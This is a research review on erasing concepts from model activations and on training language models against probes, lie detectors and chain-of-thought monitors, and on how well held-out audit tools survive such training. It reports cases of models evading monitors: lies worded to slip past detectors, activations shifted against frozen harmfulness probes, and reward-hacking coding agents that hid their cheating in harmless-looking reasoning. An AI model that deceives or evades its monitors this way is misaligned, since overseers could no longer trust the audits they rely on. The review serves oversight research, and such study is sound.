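On word embeddings, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7 percent.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tried non-linear classifiers on the treated vectors. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, but an RBF classifier did no better than guessing, and clusters of the vectors no longer matched gender. An auditor who ran only the RBF classifier and the clustering, the two tests Gonen and Goldberg used, would have concluded that gender was gone. A single classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been removed, even if the classifier is non-linear and the removal method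 was not trained against it.

The procedure can also stop too early. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to remove the signal for whether an answer is correct from five language models. After 32 rounds of the procedure, it could still detect correctness with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75. Another linear method lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance level, in all five models.

### The condition for a linear guarantee

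Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found that no linear classifier achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise.

If every class has the same mean, no linear classifier can get a lower average loss than one that gives every input the same score, provided the loss is convex. A linear score w·x + b averages to w·μ + b over a class with mean μ, so equal means give every class the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. Giving every input that score therefore does at least as well as the original classifier.

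For the other direction, take two classes with means μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of inputs in class 1. At the best constant guess, where w = 0, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step in w against the gradient lowers the loss.

Their method, LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two classes with difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀, overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it replaces x with

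$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

This removes a single dimension. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable.

Much information about a concept can remain in a vector even when the two classes have the same mean. Suppose the vector has one coordinate, x, and the classes are equally common. In class B, x is always 0. In class A, x is −3 for a quarter of the inputs and 1 for the rest, so its mean is also 0.

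| Reader | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 50% | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted with cross-entropy loss | 50% | 0.5 |
| Score x, "class A" if x > 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Score \|x\|, "class A" if \|x\| > 0.5 | 100% | 1 |

The non-linear reader separates the classes perfectly. The linear threshold at 0.5 also does well, which is possible because the guarantee concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Logistic regression doesn't find this threshold because any slope that favours the inputs at 1 gives those at −3 a badly wrong score, which the loss penalises heavily.

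*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully fitted logistic regression must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to compute LEACE. This follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence about new data or other classifiers.

### Subgroups and later layers

A guarantee for a whole dataset doesn't cover the groups within it. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because the tube would reveal past treatment.

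Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean vectors of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that the tube makes no difference to the mean within each diagnosis. If, say, 80 percent of patients with a tube and 20 percent of those without one have a collapsed lung, the means of the two tube groups differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀). LEACE makes this difference zero. After that, either m₁ and m₀ are equal and no linear classifier can detect the disease, or the tube does make a difference to the mean within a diagnosis. In He and colleagues' tests, the tube remained detectable within diagnoses after LEACE.

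The same problem may explain a result of Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used the vectors to predict professions. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised it correctly for men and for women. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons within a profession.

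Later layers can also rebuild an erased attribute. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from one layer of a transformer. A probe refitted at that layer explained none of the variation in the measure, but a new probe after the next attention step explained 91 percent, almost exactly as much as without the erasure. An auditor who tested only the edited layer would have missed the recovery. To prevent rebuilding, Belrose and colleagues erase the attribute at every layer in turn, computing each edit from activations that already reflect the earlier edits.

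### Larger language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) repeated the comparison on 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three attributes from a middle layer: a person's gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After each treatment, they trained a small neural network as a new probe. The table gives the probes' average accuracy in percent.

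| Attribute | Guessing | After LEACE | Spread also equalised | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |

In these models too, then, a non-linear probe can still read much of what LEACE hides from linear ones. For the column "Spread also equalised", a further step after LEACE removed the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread, the kind of difference that identified class A in the small example. This step was enough to hide sycophancy from the probe, but not gender. The averages conceal large differences between models. After LEACE, the probe read sycophancy with 92 percent accuracy in Mistral-7B but did no better than guessing in three Qwen2.5 models.

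The full method repeatedly trains a neural network to find the attribute and shifts the vectors to make it fail. Its near-perfect scores are less convincing because the final probe is another small neural network, similar to the one the method trains against, and because Avitan and colleagues report each model's score from the editing step at which this probe came closest to guessing. Many scores equal the guessing rate to three decimal places, as they would if the probe always named the more common class. This could mean that nothing was left to find or that the probe's 200 training steps were too few.

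Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to erase an attribute so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. They train a network to produce a new vector that is statistically independent of the attribute but still lets another network reconstruct the original vector when also given the attribute. Meeting both goals exactly would guarantee erasure, but they note that training may not do so in practice. On DeepSeek-7B, a new classifier predicted gender with about 57 percent accuracy, while profession could still be predicted with 76 percent accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were about 63 and 81 percent.

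Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing all non-linear classifiers from detecting an attribute requires either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representations could still contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical classifier could detect.

### From readable information to behaviour

Amnesic probing showed that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read. Belrose and colleagues repeated that experiment with LEACE, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it at any layer up to layer 8 changed word prediction only slightly, and erasing it at layer 11 did the most harm, although linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers.

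Erasing information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting equally many random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so someone who used only that eraser would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

An output that no longer predicts a feature doesn't prove that the network has lost the information. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to stop predicting one feature of their input while still predicting the others. With the encoder fixed, the AUROC of the output for that feature fell to 0.505, close to chance. Restoring only that output's bias, a single number, raised it to 0.815.

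When training could also change the encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's AUROC on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible classifiers still found traces of the feature. How much a held-out probe can recover therefore depends partly on which weights training can change.

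## Training language models against probes, then reading them with other probes

When researchers train a language model against a probe, what other probes can still read afterwards depends on what training could change. A linear probe gives an answer the score

$$z = w^\top h_\theta(y) + b$$

where y is the text of the answer, $h_\theta(y)$ stands for the activations that a model with weights θ computes for that text, and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. Training can lower the score by making the model write a different text, which is what the developer wants. It can also change the activations for the same text, and then the model behaves as before.

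If gradients pass through a frozen probe, training can lower the probe's score by changing either the model's text or its activations. If the developer keeps refitting the probe, a change in the activations lowers the score only until the next refit. If the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the original model, θ in the formula is fixed and only a change in the text can lower the score, although the model may still learn wording that misleads the probe.

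### Drift without a probe in training

Probes can lose accuracy even when a model isn't trained against them. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz trained Google's Gemma-3-1B to reply less toxically to toxic online comments. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. Depending on the run, either a probe or a text-only classifier picked the least and most toxic of the five. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. In the probe run, the probe only chose the replies, and in the classifier run, no probe was used in training.

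The original model gave toxic replies to 23 percent of test comments. The table shows the results after training, with AUROC for the probes.

| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

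The held-out probes did worst after the training run that used no probe. That run could not have rewarded the model for misleading a probe, so the likely cause is drift, the change in activations that any training causes. A decline in a held-out probe's performance after training against another probe is therefore not by itself evidence that evasion transferred. Researchers need to compare that performance with the same probe's performance on a model that had similar training without any probe.

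The refitted probes' score of 0.770 is oddly low. The old probes still reached 0.866, so the activations contained at least that much linear information about toxicity, and a refitted probe should have found it. The refitted probes may have had too few toxic examples. Wehner and Fritz fitted each original probe to 500 replies. If they used 500 again, only about 55 would have been toxic after the classifier run, compared with about 115 before training. An auditor who refits a probe on the output of a model that rarely misbehaves will also have few examples of misbehavior.

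Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on a probe's choices gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe uses. But DPO compares only the probabilities of two texts, however they were ranked, so it doesn't directly optimize the activations in any of these runs. Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. The classifier run is a good reason to suspect drift, but the higher scores in the probe runs are weak evidence that training on a probe's choices protects other probes.

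Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured drift on a larger scale by freezing probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals, then testing them after routine updates to two models, with two and seven billion parameters. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 1 to 3 percent of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in about 43 percent of tests and left the AUROC below 0.7 in 14 percent. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently.

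*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that frozen probes in small models were close to chance after 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then fitted a linear map, with an offset, between the old and new activations for the same inputs. This needs no labels, and it restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the probes' lost performance, so the drift is more than a rotation.

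Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all of its lost accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe that identifies which item a prompt has assigned to a given name, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model for its code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with a probe refitted at each checkpoint. About half of the loss remained after refitting, even though the training didn't use any probes.

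Drift can also be harmless to a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation by an angle φ were the only change, the probe would keep a fraction cos φ of the separation between the classes, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees.

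Drift can make a probe's fixed threshold unreliable even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1 percent of benign prompts, then ran 18 tests on models that had received public updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, rising in the worst case from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests of their first phase. An auditor who relies on a held-out probe should therefore reset its threshold after any training.

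### Gradients through a frozen probe

Wehner and Fritz also tried a direct penalty when fine-tuning Gemma on toxic comments. They added a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity to the ordinary loss, so that gradients passed through the probe into the model. They wanted Gemma to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic.

| Fine-tuning | Toxic replies | Probes used in penalty | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
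|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 (measured only) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty barely affected the behaviour. Toxicity was measured on 100 replies, so the difference is three replies, and in another comparison the unpenalised model gave 40 percent toxic replies instead of 38. Compared with fine-tuning without a penalty, AUROC fell by about 0.03 for the penalised probe, interpreted in the paper as partial evasion, and by about 0.01 for the held-out probes.

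The effect on held-out probes may have been small partly because the probes pointed in quite different directions. Ten probes, each fitted to its own 500 examples, had weights with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The penalty pushes activations against the direction of the probe it uses. If two probes have weights of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.25, moving the activations directly against the first probe's direction lowers the second's score by only 1 for every 4 it takes off the first's. But probes with different weights can still give similar scores, because many of the activations' coordinates vary together.

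Wehner and Fritz think that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless replies alike, which AUROC would not show. A later experiment with stronger pressure found just this. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful. The researchers chose two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. At each step the model answers harmful and benign prompts, and the probes score every token of its answers. The loss is

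$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of answer tokens and $z_k(h_t)$ is probe k's score for the activations at token t, with positive scores meaning harmful. A token adds nothing to the first term once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. The second term penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on ordinary instructions, and β sets its weight. The researchers used either one linear probe or a group of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any one of them does.

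With frozen probes, the first term fell to zero, but both models' harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The models clearly evaded the probes, which no longer detected any harm even though the models still gave harmful answers.

Plots show that the activations for harmful and benign answers moved together, against the probe's direction, until the harmful ones had crossed the boundary. For a single linear probe with weight vector w, replacing every activation h with $h - c\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ lowers every score by exactly c, so a large enough c brings the loss to zero without changing the ranking of harmful and benign answers. Later layers can undo this shift, so the model's answers need not change. The loss allows this because it never compares harmful answers with benign ones.

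An auditor could detect such a shift without a new probe by checking whether the frozen probe's scores for benign text have also dropped sharply. If they have, the threshold is out of date, whether the cause was evasion or drift. Resetting the threshold on benign text, as Shire and Kim did after ordinary updates, would correct for a uniform shift. It would not help if training had moved the harmful answers towards the benign ones, as in the two-dimensional probe example.

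### Probes that follow the model

The same researchers then retrained the probes after each change to the model, for another 500 or 2,000 steps on the original 1,500 labelled texts, using the current model's activations. A uniform shift in activations no longer helps the model evade the probes, because the labelled texts' activations shift too, and the refitted boundary moves with them. By the end of training, the linear probe's direction could be almost at right angles to its starting direction.

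With updated probes, the models' answers became substantially less harmful, and the researchers could select checkpoints that kept at least 95 percent of the original performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. But at those checkpoints, the models explicitly refused in at most 1 percent of their answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the altered Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. Such text lowers the harmfulness score because it is harmless, but developers would not want a model to respond this way.

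The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against probes for dishonesty in 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 when trained against one linear probe per layer, 0.70 against a group of non-linear probes and 0.75 against a group of linear ones. Its answers stayed coherent. For example, the original model wrote an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while a trained one disputed the premise. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the same prompts.

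### Whether monitoring survived

The researchers conclude that their method preserves monitoring, because linear probes fitted from scratch after training did almost as well as probes did before it. They cite this as evidence against the view that interpretability signals should never be used in training. The table gives the best AUROC across all layers.

| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
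|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One frozen probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| One updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Updated group of 16 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

For harmfulness, refitted probes score almost the same whether the models were trained against a frozen probe, which they evaded, or an updated one, which changed their behaviour. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a refitted probe's high AUROC whether training corrected a model. A high AUROC shows that the activations still separate the labelled texts, and the auditor would then have to apply the probe to the model's answers.

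The refitted probes were tested on harmful and harmless texts from fixed datasets, which the researchers passed through the trained models, rather than on the trained models' own answers. Further tests used answers that the original models had written before training. Refitted probes for harmfulness scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those and other sets of text. Fixed texts supply plenty of harmful examples even when the trained model rarely misbehaves. But a trained model might express or represent harm differently in its own answers, and these tests would not detect that.

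The researchers show only one example of a refitted probe reading a trained model's own text, which is an answer to a request about a bomb. The answer is a harmless recipe, yet the probe scores the word "bomb" highest. They take this as a sign that harmfulness remains detectable, but it could equally mean that the probe responds to alarming words. Tsatsos also found this problem in probes that models had not been trained against, which flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign requests that merely sounded harmful.

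Another reason the labelled texts stayed separable is that the loss penalised high probe scores only on the model's own answers. The labelled texts were used to refit the probes, and the model was not rewarded for making them harder to tell apart. In Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial removal experiments, by contrast, the encoder was rewarded whenever the adversary failed on the labelled data. Good probe performance on the labelled texts is therefore expected here, and it is weak evidence about whether monitoring would survive pressure to hide the concept in those texts.

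Even before training, dishonesty probes fitted on one dataset of lies reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples from that dataset but only 0.73 on MASK. After training, their AUROC on MASK was only slightly lower, at 0.69 to 0.72. Probes that rank honest and dishonest answers this poorly would be a weak check on the improvement measured by MASK.

A refitted linear probe is also barely a held-out method in this experiment, because the developer's probes were refitted at every step on the same labelled texts that the final probes used. The reported checks after training are all linear refits, so they don't show whether a non-linear probe, an attribution method or a perturbation test would agree. The experiment used non-linear probes for training, so a natural further test would have been to keep a differently built one out of training.

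### Lie detectors that the model can change only through its text

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a linear probe as its lie detector. The probe always reads the activations of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when judging text from a trained one, so the trained model cannot evade the detector just by changing its own activations.

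They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's instructions mention that an app showed unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident. The procedure works like this:

1. The researchers fit the detector to 5 percent of the examples, for which they assume reliable labels.
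2. The detector checks the deceptive answers in the rest. A lie it misses is worth 2, the truth 1 and a lie it catches −1. These values determine how often a simulated labeller prefers each answer.
3. The model learns from the resulting preferences, either through DPO or through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which it writes several answers to each question and learns from their relative rewards. A separate reward model, trained on the preferences, scores them.

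The reward values simulate a user who prefers a convincing lie to the truth. If the detector catches a share t of ordinary lies, a model that lies without adapting to the detector gets an average reward of −t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t, which is more than the truth's reward of 1 only if t is below one third. If the detector catches more than a third of ordinary lies, lying gets a higher average reward than the truth only if the model can word its lies to evade detection.

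GRPO found ways to word lies so that the detector missed them. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, the trained models deceived in more than 85 percent of their answers. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, lied in 93 percent of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Another, trained with a detector that caught 95 percent, lied in only 8 percent. Cundy and Gleave think an accurate detector leaves too few successful lies in the data for the reward model to learn what they have in common.

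DPO kept deception below 25 percent with realistic detectors. In DPO, the model trains on one fixed pair of answers per question and doesn't generate its own, so it has much less opportunity to learn what the detector misses. With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, a DPO-trained model lied in 15 percent of its answers, compared with 22 percent for the original Llama.

The results also depended on the penalty for moving away from a mostly honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception under GRPO towards zero, while with a weak penalty about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, the answers all followed one template: they opened with a remark about responding with caution and called the incident an initial report. This is evasion through wording alone, and a person reading a few dozen answers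 would notice it. Answers at the default setting were more varied and fluent.

The evasion depended partly on the detector's threshold. Many lies from the model that deceived in 93 percent of its answers scored just below the threshold but far above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. A frozen probe under gradient pressure failed in a similar way, although in that case training changed the activations rather than the text. Cundy and Gleave mainly varied the accuracy and threshold of one kind of detector, so their results provide little evidence about whether the lies would also mislead a detector built differently. They advise developers to use detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, prefer methods like DPO, keep the penalty strong and exclude additional monitors from labelling.

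### Rewards read from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes monitors the model's text, finding factual claims and estimating whether each is false. The model must then keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two other probes score its retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

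During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so a shift like the one that defeated the frozen harmfulness probes would not raise the reward. The reward also depends on whether the original model rates the text as readable and on topic, to discourage odd wording.

Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this reduction came from monitoring and correcting the trained model's output. The trained model's first drafts accounted for 10 percentage points. Inserting corrections as the model wrote accounted for another 35, because the model then made fewer errors in the text that followed. Fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves accounted for the remaining 13. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly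 31 percent.

They then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. The model wrote 32 responses for each flagged claim, and the probes chose the best. The chosen responses succeeded about equally often whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's, so reinforcement learning had apparently left the probes' ranking intact. This was one run, and it tested how the probes ranked responses, not whether a fixed threshold still worked. The ranking may have survived because the rewards came from a frozen copy of the model, which meant training put no pressure on the trained model's activations to change the probes' scores. Confirming this would require a run with rewards from the trained model's own activations.

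The monitor probes come closer to a held-out method because their scores never entered the reward, although they did select the claims for training. On the trained model, 85 percent of the claims they flagged were false (the precision), but they flagged only 56 percent of all false claims (the recall). When corrections were kept out of the running text, precision was 88 percent and recall was 61 percent. These results don't show whether training weakened the monitor, because it was validated on the original model under different conditions. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 in that validation, where it was given exact claim boundaries, but in use it relied on the other probe to find them.

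All the authors work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has an interest in showing that they are useful in training. They estimate that the reward probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same claims with web search. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so a claim that it wrongly accepts could count as an improvement at every stage. The authors did audit its judgments by hand.

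Cundy and Gleave's detector read a frozen copy too, and their models still learned to evade it. One difference is that their experiment rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, so a model could earn more by exploiting the detector's weaknesses. Goodfire's reward had no separate term favouring false claims, and a good correction earned as much as a misleading one with the same probe score. Prasad and colleagues believe that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, but say this may change with further optimisation. Their run lasted 360 steps, and the share of successful corrections was still rising when it ended.

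## How much protection a reserved audit tool gives

A developer who keeps a probe or attribution method out of training gives up a training signal to have a check on the finished model. The quality of that check depends on how often the developer uses it and whether it misses the same flaws as the tools used in training.

### The argument for a held-out test set

Machine-learning researchers set test data aside because a model's score on the data it learned from is a poor guide to how it will do on new data. The same reasoning supports keeping interpretability tools out of training. Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's output, never on what an interpretability technique reveals about how the model produced it, because they need the technique to detect misbehaviour. Once the technique's reading becomes part of the training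 objective, a good reading may mean either that the model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to evade the technique. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Mowshowitz's main evidence comes from OpenAI's experiments with the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's coding agents had learned to cheat, for example by returning whatever value a test expected without doing the work. A monitor that read their chains of thought detected this far more accurately than one that saw only their actions. OpenAI then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. At first this produced more capable agents that cheated no more than agents trained without the monitor. With further training, the agents learned to write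 harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating, and the monitor no longer detected it. He thinks this behavior appears later because fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to find than not cheating. If he is right, a short training run can look safe when a longer one would not.

These experiments show that a monitor can fail after a model is trained against it. They don't test whether a held-out probe would have failed too. Reserving a tool is useful even if training doesn't ruin every tool, because a developer who has trained on all of them sees clean readings whether the model has improved or has learned to evade them, and has no unused tool to check which happened.

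### Replies

The opposing argument begins with the claim that outputs are a weak training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* notes that a model can produce outputs that satisfy an objective without being aligned, and may even manipulate its own training. It may be much easier to use activations than behaviour to specify some of what developers want, such as a model that behaves well for the right reasons and not just because it recognises a test. Developers also routinely train on ratings of a model's answers, which are an imperfect measure too. If that is acceptable, a ban on optimising another imperfect measure needs evidence about how reliable that measure remains under training.

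Defenders of the ban argue that because activations come before the output, an auditor who suspects that training has only made the outputs look better can still examine the activations. If training has shaped the activations too, they argue, the auditor has nothing earlier in the computation to examine.

Training may spoil the activations for some methods and not others. A model that evades a linear probe may remain readable to a non-linear one, or to a probe for a different concept. Among the image classifiers, Heo and colleagues' ResNet50 could mislead Grad-CAM without misleading LRP, but training against LRP often misled Grad-CAM as well. The damage also depends on the objective. Training tends to find the easiest solution, so a penalty should do less damage where the wanted behaviour is easy to learn and evasion is hard. Evasion becomes much more likely if the model can only earn its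 reward by doing what the probe detects.

People who agree on this much still disagree about probes that the developer keeps refitting. To escape such a probe, training would have to make the information unreadable to every probe of that kind, which would leave the auditor worse off than evasion of a frozen probe would. The harmfulness and dishonesty experiments are evidence against this worry, because fresh linear probes still worked after such training, at least on fixed texts. But even this argument against Mowshowitz's rule relies on probes that were fitted after training ended and so were not part of the training objective.

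Reserving an audit tool is useful only to the extent that the tool is reliable. If present lie detectors are too unreliable to decide whether a model is safe, a developer loses little by training against one. The loss is also limited to the trained model and its descendants, because the same probe method can still serve as a held-out test for a model that never had this training.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts Mowshowitz's argument for language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. He defends one exception, modelled on the human brain. A person can feel distress just from believing that a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside its own model of the world. On Byrnes's account, this reward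 changes what the person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that trigger it, so reading those beliefs creates no gradient that would make the reading less reliable. He says that brains store and update beliefs and desires separately, and that this is a huge difference from language models.

Byrnes later added a correction. If a system happens to form a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make that plan more frequent, even though the reward didn't create it. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, which read a frozen copy of the model, sometimes failed in much this way.

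### Using up a reserve without a gradient

Human choices can have the same effect as a reward. Mowshowitz reproduces a dialogue which makes the point that selection pressure remains even when the gradient is blocked from reaching the chain of thought. He thinks any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model adds to that pressure. In an example he quotes from OpenAI's paper, engineers who fix only the training environment bugs that the monitor helped them find may push the model towards exploits the monitor can't detect. OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect.

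Repeated audits raise the chance that some flawed model passes, even if no gradient flows through the audit tool and its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of passing a reserved audit, and the developers retrain and audit again after every failure. If they produce 20 flawed models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

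That figure assumes that retraining never removes the flaw. Let g be the share of retrained models that really are free of it, and suppose such models pass 90 percent of the time. The first model to pass is then flawed with probability

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-g)}{0.05\,(1-g)+0.9\,g}$$

however many attempts it took. If the developers instead train against the tool until every model passes, a pass carries no information, and the probability of a flaw is simply 1 − g.

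| Share of retrained models without the flaw | Passing model is flawed, tool reserved | Passing model is flawed, tool trained against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% | 90% |
| 1% | 85% | 99% |

Using a tool to reject models is therefore much safer than using it to train them, provided the developers' methods have a fair chance of fixing the problem. If those methods almost never work, most models that pass the audit will still have the problem. A long series of failed audits is a sign that the methods may be this ineffective.

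Developers also learn from failed audits, which the table doesn't account for. They look at what the tool flagged and change their training accordingly, so selecting models with the tool becomes more like training against it. If each failure raised a flawed model's chance of passing by another 5 percentage points, six attempts would give a 69 percent chance of a false pass. Retries can also be less dangerous than independent attempts when the retrained models are close copies of one another, because a tool that catches the flaw in the first will probably catch it in the rest.

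### Lessons from reused test data

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with ordinary test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote among 500 of the strongest. It scored over 63 percent on both the training and held-out cases. Using the held-out cases only to confirm individual correlations was enough to make them unreliable as a test of the final classifier.

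Their remedy is to let the analyst query the held-out data only through an algorithm. For each question, it compares the average on the training cases with the average on the held-out cases. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation, with a threshold of 0.04, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out cases. When 20 of the variables did carry some information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

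A simpler result of theirs shows why the form of the answers matters. Suppose a check has probability β of misleading an analyst who has learned nothing from the held-out data. If the analyst has already received answers that fit into k bits, the probability is at most 2ᵏβ. Ten pass-or-fail answers are ten bits, so they multiply the risk by at most 1,024. Ten scores reported to three decimal places carry about 100 bits, which makes the bound useless. An auditor who returns only a verdict therefore gives developers much less information than one who returns a score or a heatmap, but this also makes it harder for honest developers to find the fault.

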